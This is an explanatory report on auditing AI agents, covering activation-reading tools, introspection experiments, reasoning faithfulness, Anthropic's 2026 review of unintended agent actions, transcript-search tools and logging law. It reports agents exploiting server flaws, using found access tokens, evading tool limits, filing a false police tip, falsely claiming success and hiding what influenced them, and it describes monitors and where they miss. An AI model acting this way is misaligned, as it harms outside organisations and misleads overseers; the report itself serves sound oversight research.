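An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding words, so a reader could work out those words and then comment on them, as anyone with the transcript could. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion, and it makes impressive readings hard to interpret.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs of copying in an NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so copying can account for much of a good score.

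Torrielli and colleagues provide the best evidence that restatement isn't the whole explanation. They took models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" and gave them identical prompts containing none of these words. At tokens where the text was the same, the NLA named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time, so the difference must have come from the activations.

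However, researchers had planted these secrets through training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma's answer gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, this error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it.

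The researchers collected many such cases automatically, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. Some instances of Claude received only the transcript, while others could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features with short labels. None of the tools improved the predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results.

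The tools did affect individual predictions. For the function above, the NLA's description included "a random integer between min and max", which helped Claude suspect the names. Misleading or missing information in other cases cancelled out these gains. The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An NLA is therefore unlikely to replace ablation as a test of whether a stale memory changed a booking.

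In a post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues defend using these tools in audits. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, while auditors often study more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. Auditors may also want to know whether a model recognised that it was hiding something, whatever caused its behaviour. The researchers still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

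### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will learn the truth from a description. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "refund" and "cancellation" in every description, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The score would stay the same, but every description of a refund would mislead an auditor.

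Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï found some private conventions in the NLA for Gemma but not in the one for Qwen. These conventions didn't explain the main weakness of either NLA.

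That weakness is in telling similar accounts apart. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations per model, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A language model had to pick out the true one. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% with the NLA's descriptions for Qwen, about 25% with those for Gemma, and 19% with an activation oracle's answers. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The NLAs were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. This is expected, since their training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation but not for ruling out similar false accounts.

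*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from Qwen's NLA with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses information that is present. When checked on a topic known to be in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

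Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the NLA. During the model's training, small additional predictors keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, so that an independent probe can check the claims in the NLA's output. On Pythia-160M, a very small model, this improved the probe's score for distinguishing true and false claims, from 0.82 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. But a developer has to choose the facts in advance, so the method wouldn't help with a problem nobody had thought of. The developer also has to retrain the model, which would be expensive for a large one.

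In one of Anthropic's experiments, a user asked Claude for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the difference between the two versions to adjust Claude's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward, though even a successful edit leaves room for doubt.

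Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The adjustment may have worked like adding "even numbers carry a penalty" to the prompt. The activation would then affect the choice, but it might represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief. They also criticise Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for describing it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Their criticism seems fair, since the technical paper recommends using descriptions to form hypotheses and testing them by other means.

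### Reading a modified model

Developers often modify a model after release, and training a new NLA for every version would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the original NLA still works on 20 modified versions of each of four open models, all lightly trained to conceal a secret word. The table shows the average change in FVE compared with the original model.

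| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The NLA for Llama lost the most accuracy on prompts about the secret, which is the subject an auditor would want to investigate. But its original score was high, so it still performed about as well as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen. The NLA for the ordinary Qwen model was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been changed more heavily by further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly of code. An agent built on a specialised coding model could have the same problem.

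A usable NLA can still fail to identify how a model has changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of a modified one and had the NLA describe the difference. An AI judge graded, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each method identified the change in three models trained on harmful advice. NLAs averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18, and an older technique that needs no training 3.55. An auditor that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions often began with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial or medical subject only in passing.

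### Who can use these tools

Reading activations requires access to the model's internal calculations. The company that runs a model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Anthropic has released NLAs for the four models in the table above, and people can try them on the website Neuronpedia. Bazzani and Mossing have published their training code for Qwen3-8B.

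An investigator who didn't save an open model's activations during the run can recalculate them from the model's weights and the exact text the harness sent.

Customers of a commercial model usually receive only its output. Reading an open model instead would reveal only that model's state, so customers depend on the provider to run the tools and publish the results. Anthropic does this in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. But as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out, most of the case studies in those cards don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could have learned from the transcript alone, so outsiders generally can't tell how much the tools added.

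## Agents that inspect their own context

A customer who can't read a model's activations can still ask the agent about itself. If the traveller asks how many notes the agent has, the agent can count them in its memory store, and anyone with the same list can check the answer. If the traveller asks whether the agent noticed that the March limit looked out of date, the agent has no record to consult. Its answer may reflect something in the model's internal state, or it may only be what people usually write when asked such a question, and it can sound as confident as the count of notes.

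### Token counts and warnings

A model can't reliably tell how full its context window is unless the harness adds the figure as text. MemGPT's warnings, for example, give the model a chance to save important details before older messages leave the window. MemGPT also reports errors to the model, so if the model tries to add text to a full window, it learns that the attempt failed and can try something else. Long search results are split into pages so that a single search can't overflow the window.

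*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a more gradual system called Pichay. Below 60,000 tokens, Pichay only keeps a log. Above that, it shows the model how full the window is, which five blocks of text are the largest and how to remove them. The model can ignore this advice until 100,000 tokens, which gives it time to finish what it is doing and choose what to drop. From 100,000 tokens, Pichay removes the oldest material itself and notifies the model, and from 120,000 it removes text more aggressively.

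Some current models receive a running count of the tokens they have used. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, such as "Token usage: 35000/1000000; 965000 remaining". Anthropic trains these models to use the figures so that they keep working until the end of a task instead of guessing how many tokens remain.

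A token count is easy to check but doesn't show what the context contains. After compaction, the travel agent would know from the count that it had plenty of room, but not that the summary had left out the instruction to wait for confirmation.

According to the same documentation, Claude's reasoning stays in the context while the model works through a series of tool calls, but the API removes it from later turns. If the traveller asks the next day why the agent chose the distant hotel, the model may have to infer the reason from the visible messages, much as an outsider would.

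### Listing and editing memories

An agent with a memory tool can open its own store, much as a developer can inspect an agent in Letta's viewer. Before booking in Lisbon, the agent could have listed all forty notes and found both price limits, including the one the similarity search missed. Listing every note is easy with forty short notes but impractical with forty thousand.

The agent could then delete the March limit, which would help with its next booking but make the Lisbon booking harder to investigate. Unless the software keeps old versions, an agent that later checks its store to explain the Lisbon booking will find only the €180 limit, and may conclude that it had some other reason for making the booking.

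### Reading past runs to correct mistakes

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much agents gain from the record of their own failures. Six models controlled a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one task, a card lies flat on a board and is too thin to grip from above, so the agent has to slide it to the edge and grip the part that sticks out.

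On the 34 tasks where the scene could be reset after a failure, the researchers compared two kinds of retry. In one, the agent continued with its full history, including its messages, tool calls, camera images and files. In the other, a new agent started with no history. Both kinds of retry followed the same first attempt. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts, no history | Within three attempts, with history |
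|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

The history added 12.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison with fresh agents matters because some retries succeed by luck. The agents received the whole history at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped.

The agents were much worse at explaining their failures. Opus 5.5 recovered from 43% of failures on the hardest single-trap tasks when it received only a measurement of the error, and from 93% when the researchers revealed the hidden cause. When GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they often attributed the failure to a clumsy movement and adjusted the speed or force.

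The agents also needed someone to tell them that they had failed. On two tasks where the failure was hard to see, they claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In one case, Opus 5.5 reported that it had verified the position of some cubes in a box, when two of them were resting on the box's transparent lid. The camera images and the final scene could disprove this claim, but anyone who relied on the agent's report would have been misled.

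*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in a puzzle about moving bolts between holes. After each of 24 failures, an agent wrote a structured account of what had gone wrong. The agents blamed the execution or missing observations in all 24 accounts, and recommended continuing with the failed plan in 15. They never identified the real problem, that the free holes had run out. Writing the accounts had no clear effect on whether the next attempt succeeded.

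Written lessons do help in some settings. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three methods of writing them against retrying without memory, using three models on two sets of computer tasks. One method scored higher than retrying without memory in five of the six combinations of model and task set, another in four and the third in only two. A developer would therefore need to test a method with the agent's own model and tasks.

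An agent can also store its lessons in the model's weights. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, had an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B reflect on its failed runs and trained the resulting lessons into small sets of additional weights. This raised the success rate on 165 research tasks from 38.8% to 55.8%, although an ordinary retry without the lesson accounted for 7 of the 28 recovered tasks. Putting the reflections in the context instead gave a success rate 10.3 points lower. But storing lessons in the weights makes the agent harder to inspect, because a developer can't read them there as they could in the context window.

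Agents that use past runs to improve a harness seem to need the full traces of those runs. In a text classification experiment, *Meta-Harness* (2026) gave an agent the scores of earlier harness versions and asked it to write a better version. Median accuracy was 34.6% with scores alone and 34.9% with summaries added. Full traces produced much better results, probably because the summaries left out details needed to diagnose failures.

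### Concept injection

To test whether a model can report on its internal state, researchers need to know what that state contains. Lindsey (2026) solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting known content into the model's internal state. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words:

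v = h(word) − average of h(other words)

The result, *v*, is a pattern that represents the word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, software added the pattern to the model's activations *h* at one layer, with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and did so before using the word for any other purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

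The order matters because a model could infer the injected thought from its own output. In one trial, Claude first denied noticing anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. This didn't count as a success because anyone reading the transcript could have spotted the odd word.

Lindsey found that injections didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which counts against the explanation that they make the model more likely to answer yes to anything. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought only as an excuse to mention the word, Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. However, the success rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual,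 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

Another experiment used a question closer to one an investigator might ask an agent. Lindsey put an unrelated word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the transcript. Such an answer can also be wrong, since Claude had not written the word in either case.

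### Replications and objections

Several groups have reproduced the basic result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in Qwen and Llama models and recorded no false alarms in sets of 30 and 50 control trials. The models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one, frequently "apple".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B uses largely separate mechanisms to detect an injection and to name what was injected. The version of Gemma without further training as an assistant couldn't detect injections. It reported one about as often in trials without an injection (about 42%) as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

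That later training also seems to make models reluctant to report what they detect. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original kind of test, often reported these trials as injections. The models still couldn't tell prompt manipulation from injection when each was a separate answer option. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may notice only that something is unusual.

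This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor their own activations, although the researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used. Lindsey found that Claude could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected at the same place. That suggests Claude has some ability to separate injected concepts from text, but the experiment didn't test whether it can tell an injection from a misleading prompt.

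A model may also need very little access to its internal state to pass such tests. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed OLMo 3 32B's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier that read the activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of its general training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network. Strong changes to activations are easy to detect, so a model that learns to report them may still be unable to report subtler processes.

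Models may also fail to report a state that affects their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the pattern without error. Without that training, it reported the pattern no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

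### Does a model admit what it used?

Concept injection is an unnatural situation, and for an agent with a memory it matters more whether the model will acknowledge text that influenced it. Researchers test this by planting hints, similar to the black squares in Bazzani and Mossing's test. *CRoS* (2026) scores a model only on the answers that a hint changed from right to wrong. If there are 100 such answers and the model acknowledges the hint's influence in its written reasoning for 30 of them, the score is 30%.

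The best-known experiment of this kind is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models in that experiment used hints they were given but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Models trained to reason at length may still be more open than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the comparison used only one type of hint.

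In those experiments, the hint was usually in the user's message, but an agent's memories often arrive as tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tests whether this makes a difference. Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some versions stated the user's preference directly, while others contained emails or notes from which the model had to infer it.

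For answers that matched the preference, the researchers then measured how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

OLMo's large difference is less alarming than it looks, because OLMo rarely followed preferences that came from a tool. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model followed a preference without recording the decision:

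unacknowledged use = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers followed the preference and the reasoning omitted the decision in 40% of those, the share of answers with an unrecorded decision would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The measured share was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Instructing models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often used the user's message without acknowledging it.

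These figures may include some answers that matched the user's view by chance, even though the researchers included only cases where the model took no firm position without the information. A language model judged the reasoning, and a second judge confirmed the main pattern but gave different percentages. The study covers only open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, so its figures may not apply to the latest commercial models.

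A developer who searches the travel agent's reasoning for "€120" and finds nothing therefore can't rule out the March limit.

### Which self-reports can be checked

Suppose the travel agent made the following statements after the Lisbon booking.

| Agent's statement | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|
| "I had forty notes." | A listing of the store from that time |
| "I had 60,000 tokens left." | The harness's token count |
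| "I searched for hotels before I booked." | The tool calls in the trace |
| "I read the March limit." | A saved copy of the model call |
| "The March limit decided my choice." | Repeated runs with and without the note |
| "I noticed that the limit looked out of date." | No direct check, though a tool that reads activations might offer a clue |

An investigator can check the first four statements from records alone, provided the agent could not alter those records. Checking the fifth takes an experiment. For the last, the investigator doesn't know what the model's internal state contained, whereas researchers who inject a concept control that part of the state.

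A record can still disprove some of an agent's claims about its reasons. If the agent says it chose a hotel because of a review, but the saved call contains no review, the explanation is probably false.

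## Anthropic's 2026 investigation of unintended agent actions

In 2026 Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and found that Claude models had acted on other organisations' websites in unintended ways. The agents were doing ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four categories. The table draws on Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report.

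| What Claude did | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | A university's public analysis tool gave an error, so Claude Mythos Preview extracted the tool's code and used a flaw to run its calculation on the server | Tests of web research and biology, internal tests |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about a murder | Tests of computer use, internal use |
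| Got around a token or fee that restricted data | Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in a local government map site's settings file and used it to query the server directly | A test of expert knowledge, internal use |
| Got around limits in its own web tool | Several models used free link-shortening services when an address was too long for the tool | Internal use, and a report from the operator of one such service |

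Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. The company rates their real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the descriptions against the transcripts.

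### How Anthropic found the cases

Park reports that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing test transcripts, starting in July. Anthropic had many transcripts to review because it runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times to measure average performance and catch rare behaviour. It was initially looking for something more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In some of these tests, built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

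The search found three incidents in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that in one incident a model reached a production database, and in another a model published a malicious software package.

The search also missed a set of transcripts because the AI agent Anthropic used to quickly find the relevant ones overlooked some tests that had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's records for more than six months.

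The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens, Claude would have read 92 billion tokens instead of 4.8 trillion. But Claude never reviewed the unflagged transcripts, so the search would have missed any incidents in them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

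Anthropic found most of the October cases when it changed what it was looking for. According to Park, the company moved on to tests that were meant to have internet access, and then to less serious actions on real websites. It is now checking lower-risk transcripts, its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access, so it may well find more cases.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

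Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

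The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic published its report two days later.

Anthropic contacted the police 81 days after Claude sent the tip. That delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the transcript and the time it then took to tell the police, but Fortune doesn't give the date Anthropic found the transcript. Faster searches would shorten the first period, while the second depends on how quickly a company decides to contact the people affected.

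The earlier searches could easily have missed this case. By the end of August, Anthropic had run automated monitors over tests of unreleased models to look for escapes from the test environment. Haiku 4.5 was released in October 2025, and its assignment was to use real web pages, so it hadn't escaped from anything. A reviewer looking for break-ins would have had little reason to examine a completed web form.

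The police also had a record, but people can't normally tell from the text of a tip that a language model wrote it. Anthropic's transcript connected the tip to the model and its assignment. If the company had deleted the transcript, probably nobody would have discovered where the tip came from.

"Persistence" is a less clear explanation for this case, because Fortune's account doesn't mention an obstacle that Claude was trying to get around. Submitting the form may have been the task Claude invented for that page. Park reports that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. A developer could test this by restarting the run from the stored transcript on a copy of the website, with and without an instruction not to submit forms.

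In a similar experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the cybersecurity incidents to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions, so a misleading instruction did not fully explain its behavior. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

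### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had already made some changes over the summer, which it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The main one was a classifier that checks an agent's actions during a test, whereas a transcript search can only find an action after it has happened. If a model tries aggressively to probe or escape its environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

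This classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku's internet access was expected and filling in a form isn't an escape attempt. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work. It is also modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

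Switching off the internet makes some tests less realistic. Many of the cases came from public tests of web research, which developers normally run on the live web. Park notes that such tasks are hard to imitate offline and that a company has to run them the same way others do to compare its models with theirs.

### Searching transcripts with a language model

A text search could have found the Philadelphia transcript if someone had thought to search for the website's name. A more useful search would find any run in which an agent submitted invented information, regardless of the site or wording. Tools that search by meaning use a language model to read the transcripts.

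Docent, which the non-profit research lab Transluce released in March 2025, lets a user ask a question about agent transcripts, such as "Did the agent submit a form containing information it had made up?" A language model checks each transcript against the question, picks out matching passages, and explains why they match. Docent can group similar results, and the user can open the original passage behind each one. The user can also edit a transcript at a chosen point and run the agent again from there to test a suspected cause.

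The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout uses scanners, small programs that each look for one thing. Some search for fixed patterns of text, while others ask a language model a question. A scanner returns an answer, such as yes or no, with an explanation and references to the messages that support it. Developers can compare a scanner's answers with human labels before using it on a large collection of transcripts.

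Suppose a person reads 200 transcripts and finds invented form entries in 20 of them. A scanner flags 18 of those 20, along with 9 of the other 180. It has found 90% of the real cases, and two thirds of its 27 flags are correct. That would be good enough for a collection this small, because someone can read every flagged transcript, but the same rate of false alarms would be a serious problem across millions of runs.

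Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used Docent for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents based on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. They found that instead of solving the task, some agents had searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights. The first problem could not have been detected from scores alone, because an agent that finds the answers online gets the same score as one that works them out.

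A language model can also misread a transcript or overlook the important step in a long one. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026) notes that the best model in 2025 scored only 11% on a test of finding errors in 148 agent traces. Models have improved a lot since then, but a search that returns no matches still doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. Another concern is that Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, so the reviewer might consider an action reasonable for the same reasons that the agent took it.

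### How a transcript's format affects the analysis

The transcript of one programming session can exceed ten thousand lines of JSONL, a format in which each line is a separate data record. Most of it is tool results, with the agent's decisions scattered among them. Zhang and Agrawala tested whether a language model extracts more information from such a file when software rearranges it first.

The VCC program produces three versions of a transcript with shared line numbers. The full view contains the text of the conversation and the tool calls. A short view resembles what a user would have seen and reduces each tool call to one line, with a pointer to its lines in the full view. The third view contains only passages that match a search, each labelled by its role. The labels help because "submit the form" has a different meaning in a tool call than in a web page that the agent read.

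In the experiment, one model worked through 90 practice tasks twice in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. A second model read the transcripts and wrote lessons into a memory file. The first model then attempted new tasks with that file. In one condition the second model read the raw JSONL files, and in the other it read VCC's short view and followed the pointers into the full view.

| Agent and reader | Standard tasks solved: raw, VCC | Harder tasks solved: raw, VCC | Tokens per analysis: raw, VCC |
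|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 for both | 92.9%, 94.0% | 84.7%, 86.3% | 124,000, 43,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both | 90.5%, 92.9% | 71.0%, 74.3% | 115,000, 49,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, read by Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4%, 75.6% | 53.5%, 54.7% | 131,000, 71,000 |

VCC led in all six comparisons, but by small margins. Opus's gain of 1.1 percentage points amounts to two of the 168 standard tasks, and the researchers tested each memory file only once. Having lessons of any kind mattered much more. Haiku solved 39.9% of the standard tasks without them.

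The reduction in reading is more convincing. The second model used 46% to 66% fewer tokens in total, which would save a lot of money in a search of millions of transcripts. However, the experiment measured how useful the lessons were for later tasks, so it doesn't show that VCC would help a reviewer detect misconduct. In the short view, the Philadelphia submission would probably be a single line about a web form, and the reviewer would have to follow the pointer to find that the contents were invented.

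VCC removes some material before it creates any view, although Zhang and Agrawala call the full view lossless. The removed material includes reminders that the harness inserted into the conversation, certain internal tool calls and records of API errors. The model read those reminders, and they could have influenced it, so an investigator should keep the raw file as well.

### Legal duties to keep logs

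Anthropic could investigate the January incident because it still had the transcript. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or support certain police work. A hotel-booking agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

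For systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't generally require the full text that a model read and wrote. A log of times, tool names and errors might meet the requirement in some cases, but an investigator couldn't tell from it whether an agent had made up the contents of a form. Six months can also be too short. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the one from January before Anthropic's staff found it in August. The Act also doesn't require anyone to search the logs regularly for actions like the Philadelphia tip, although it requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems.

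### The privacy cost of keeping transcripts

An agent's transcript can reveal more about people than an ordinary chat, because it also contains the emails, documents and web pages the agent opened. Many people named in this material have never used the agent and don't know the record exists. Park reports that, as far as Anthropic knows, none of the October cases involved customer data. A company that searched its customers' transcripts the same way would have to give a model, and then probably some of its staff, access to private material.

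Stored conversations can also be used for purposes their authors never expected. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. That continuing duty ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

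Removing names and other details before storage reduces the harm from a leak, but it can also remove evidence. If an agent sent the police a tip that named a suspect, an investigator would need to know whether the agent had accused a real person. Another compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks, then only the times and tool names. Under such a policy, Anthropic would have had only the times and tool names from the January run by August. These might have shown that Claude had contacted an outside server, but Anthropic would have lacked the text needed to work out why.

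## Observing many agents at once

Suppose a travel company replaces its single agent with a team of three. One keeps the traveller's notes, one searches for hotels and one makes bookings. Each has its own context window, so it learns what the others have found only if they send it a message or leave it a file. If the team books the wrong hotel, the mistake may have started in any of the three transcripts. The developer then has to find which agent it started with, as well as the step, which was all they had to find when there was one agent.

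### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. An algorithm assembled 126 teams, each for a particular task. People designed the other, Magentic-One, whose five agents include one that browses the web and one that opens files.

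A team can make several mistakes in a run, and some of them do no harm. Who&When therefore labels the decisive error. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Let τ be the original run, and τ′ the run that would have followed if one agent had acted correctly at one step and the later steps had adjusted to this. The mistake at that step is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

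If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest gets the label.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, almost half an hour per run, partly because the experts had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether it had missed the information or the information wasn't there. They did not rerun the teams with the mistake corrected, so the labels rest on their judgment of what a correction would have achieved.

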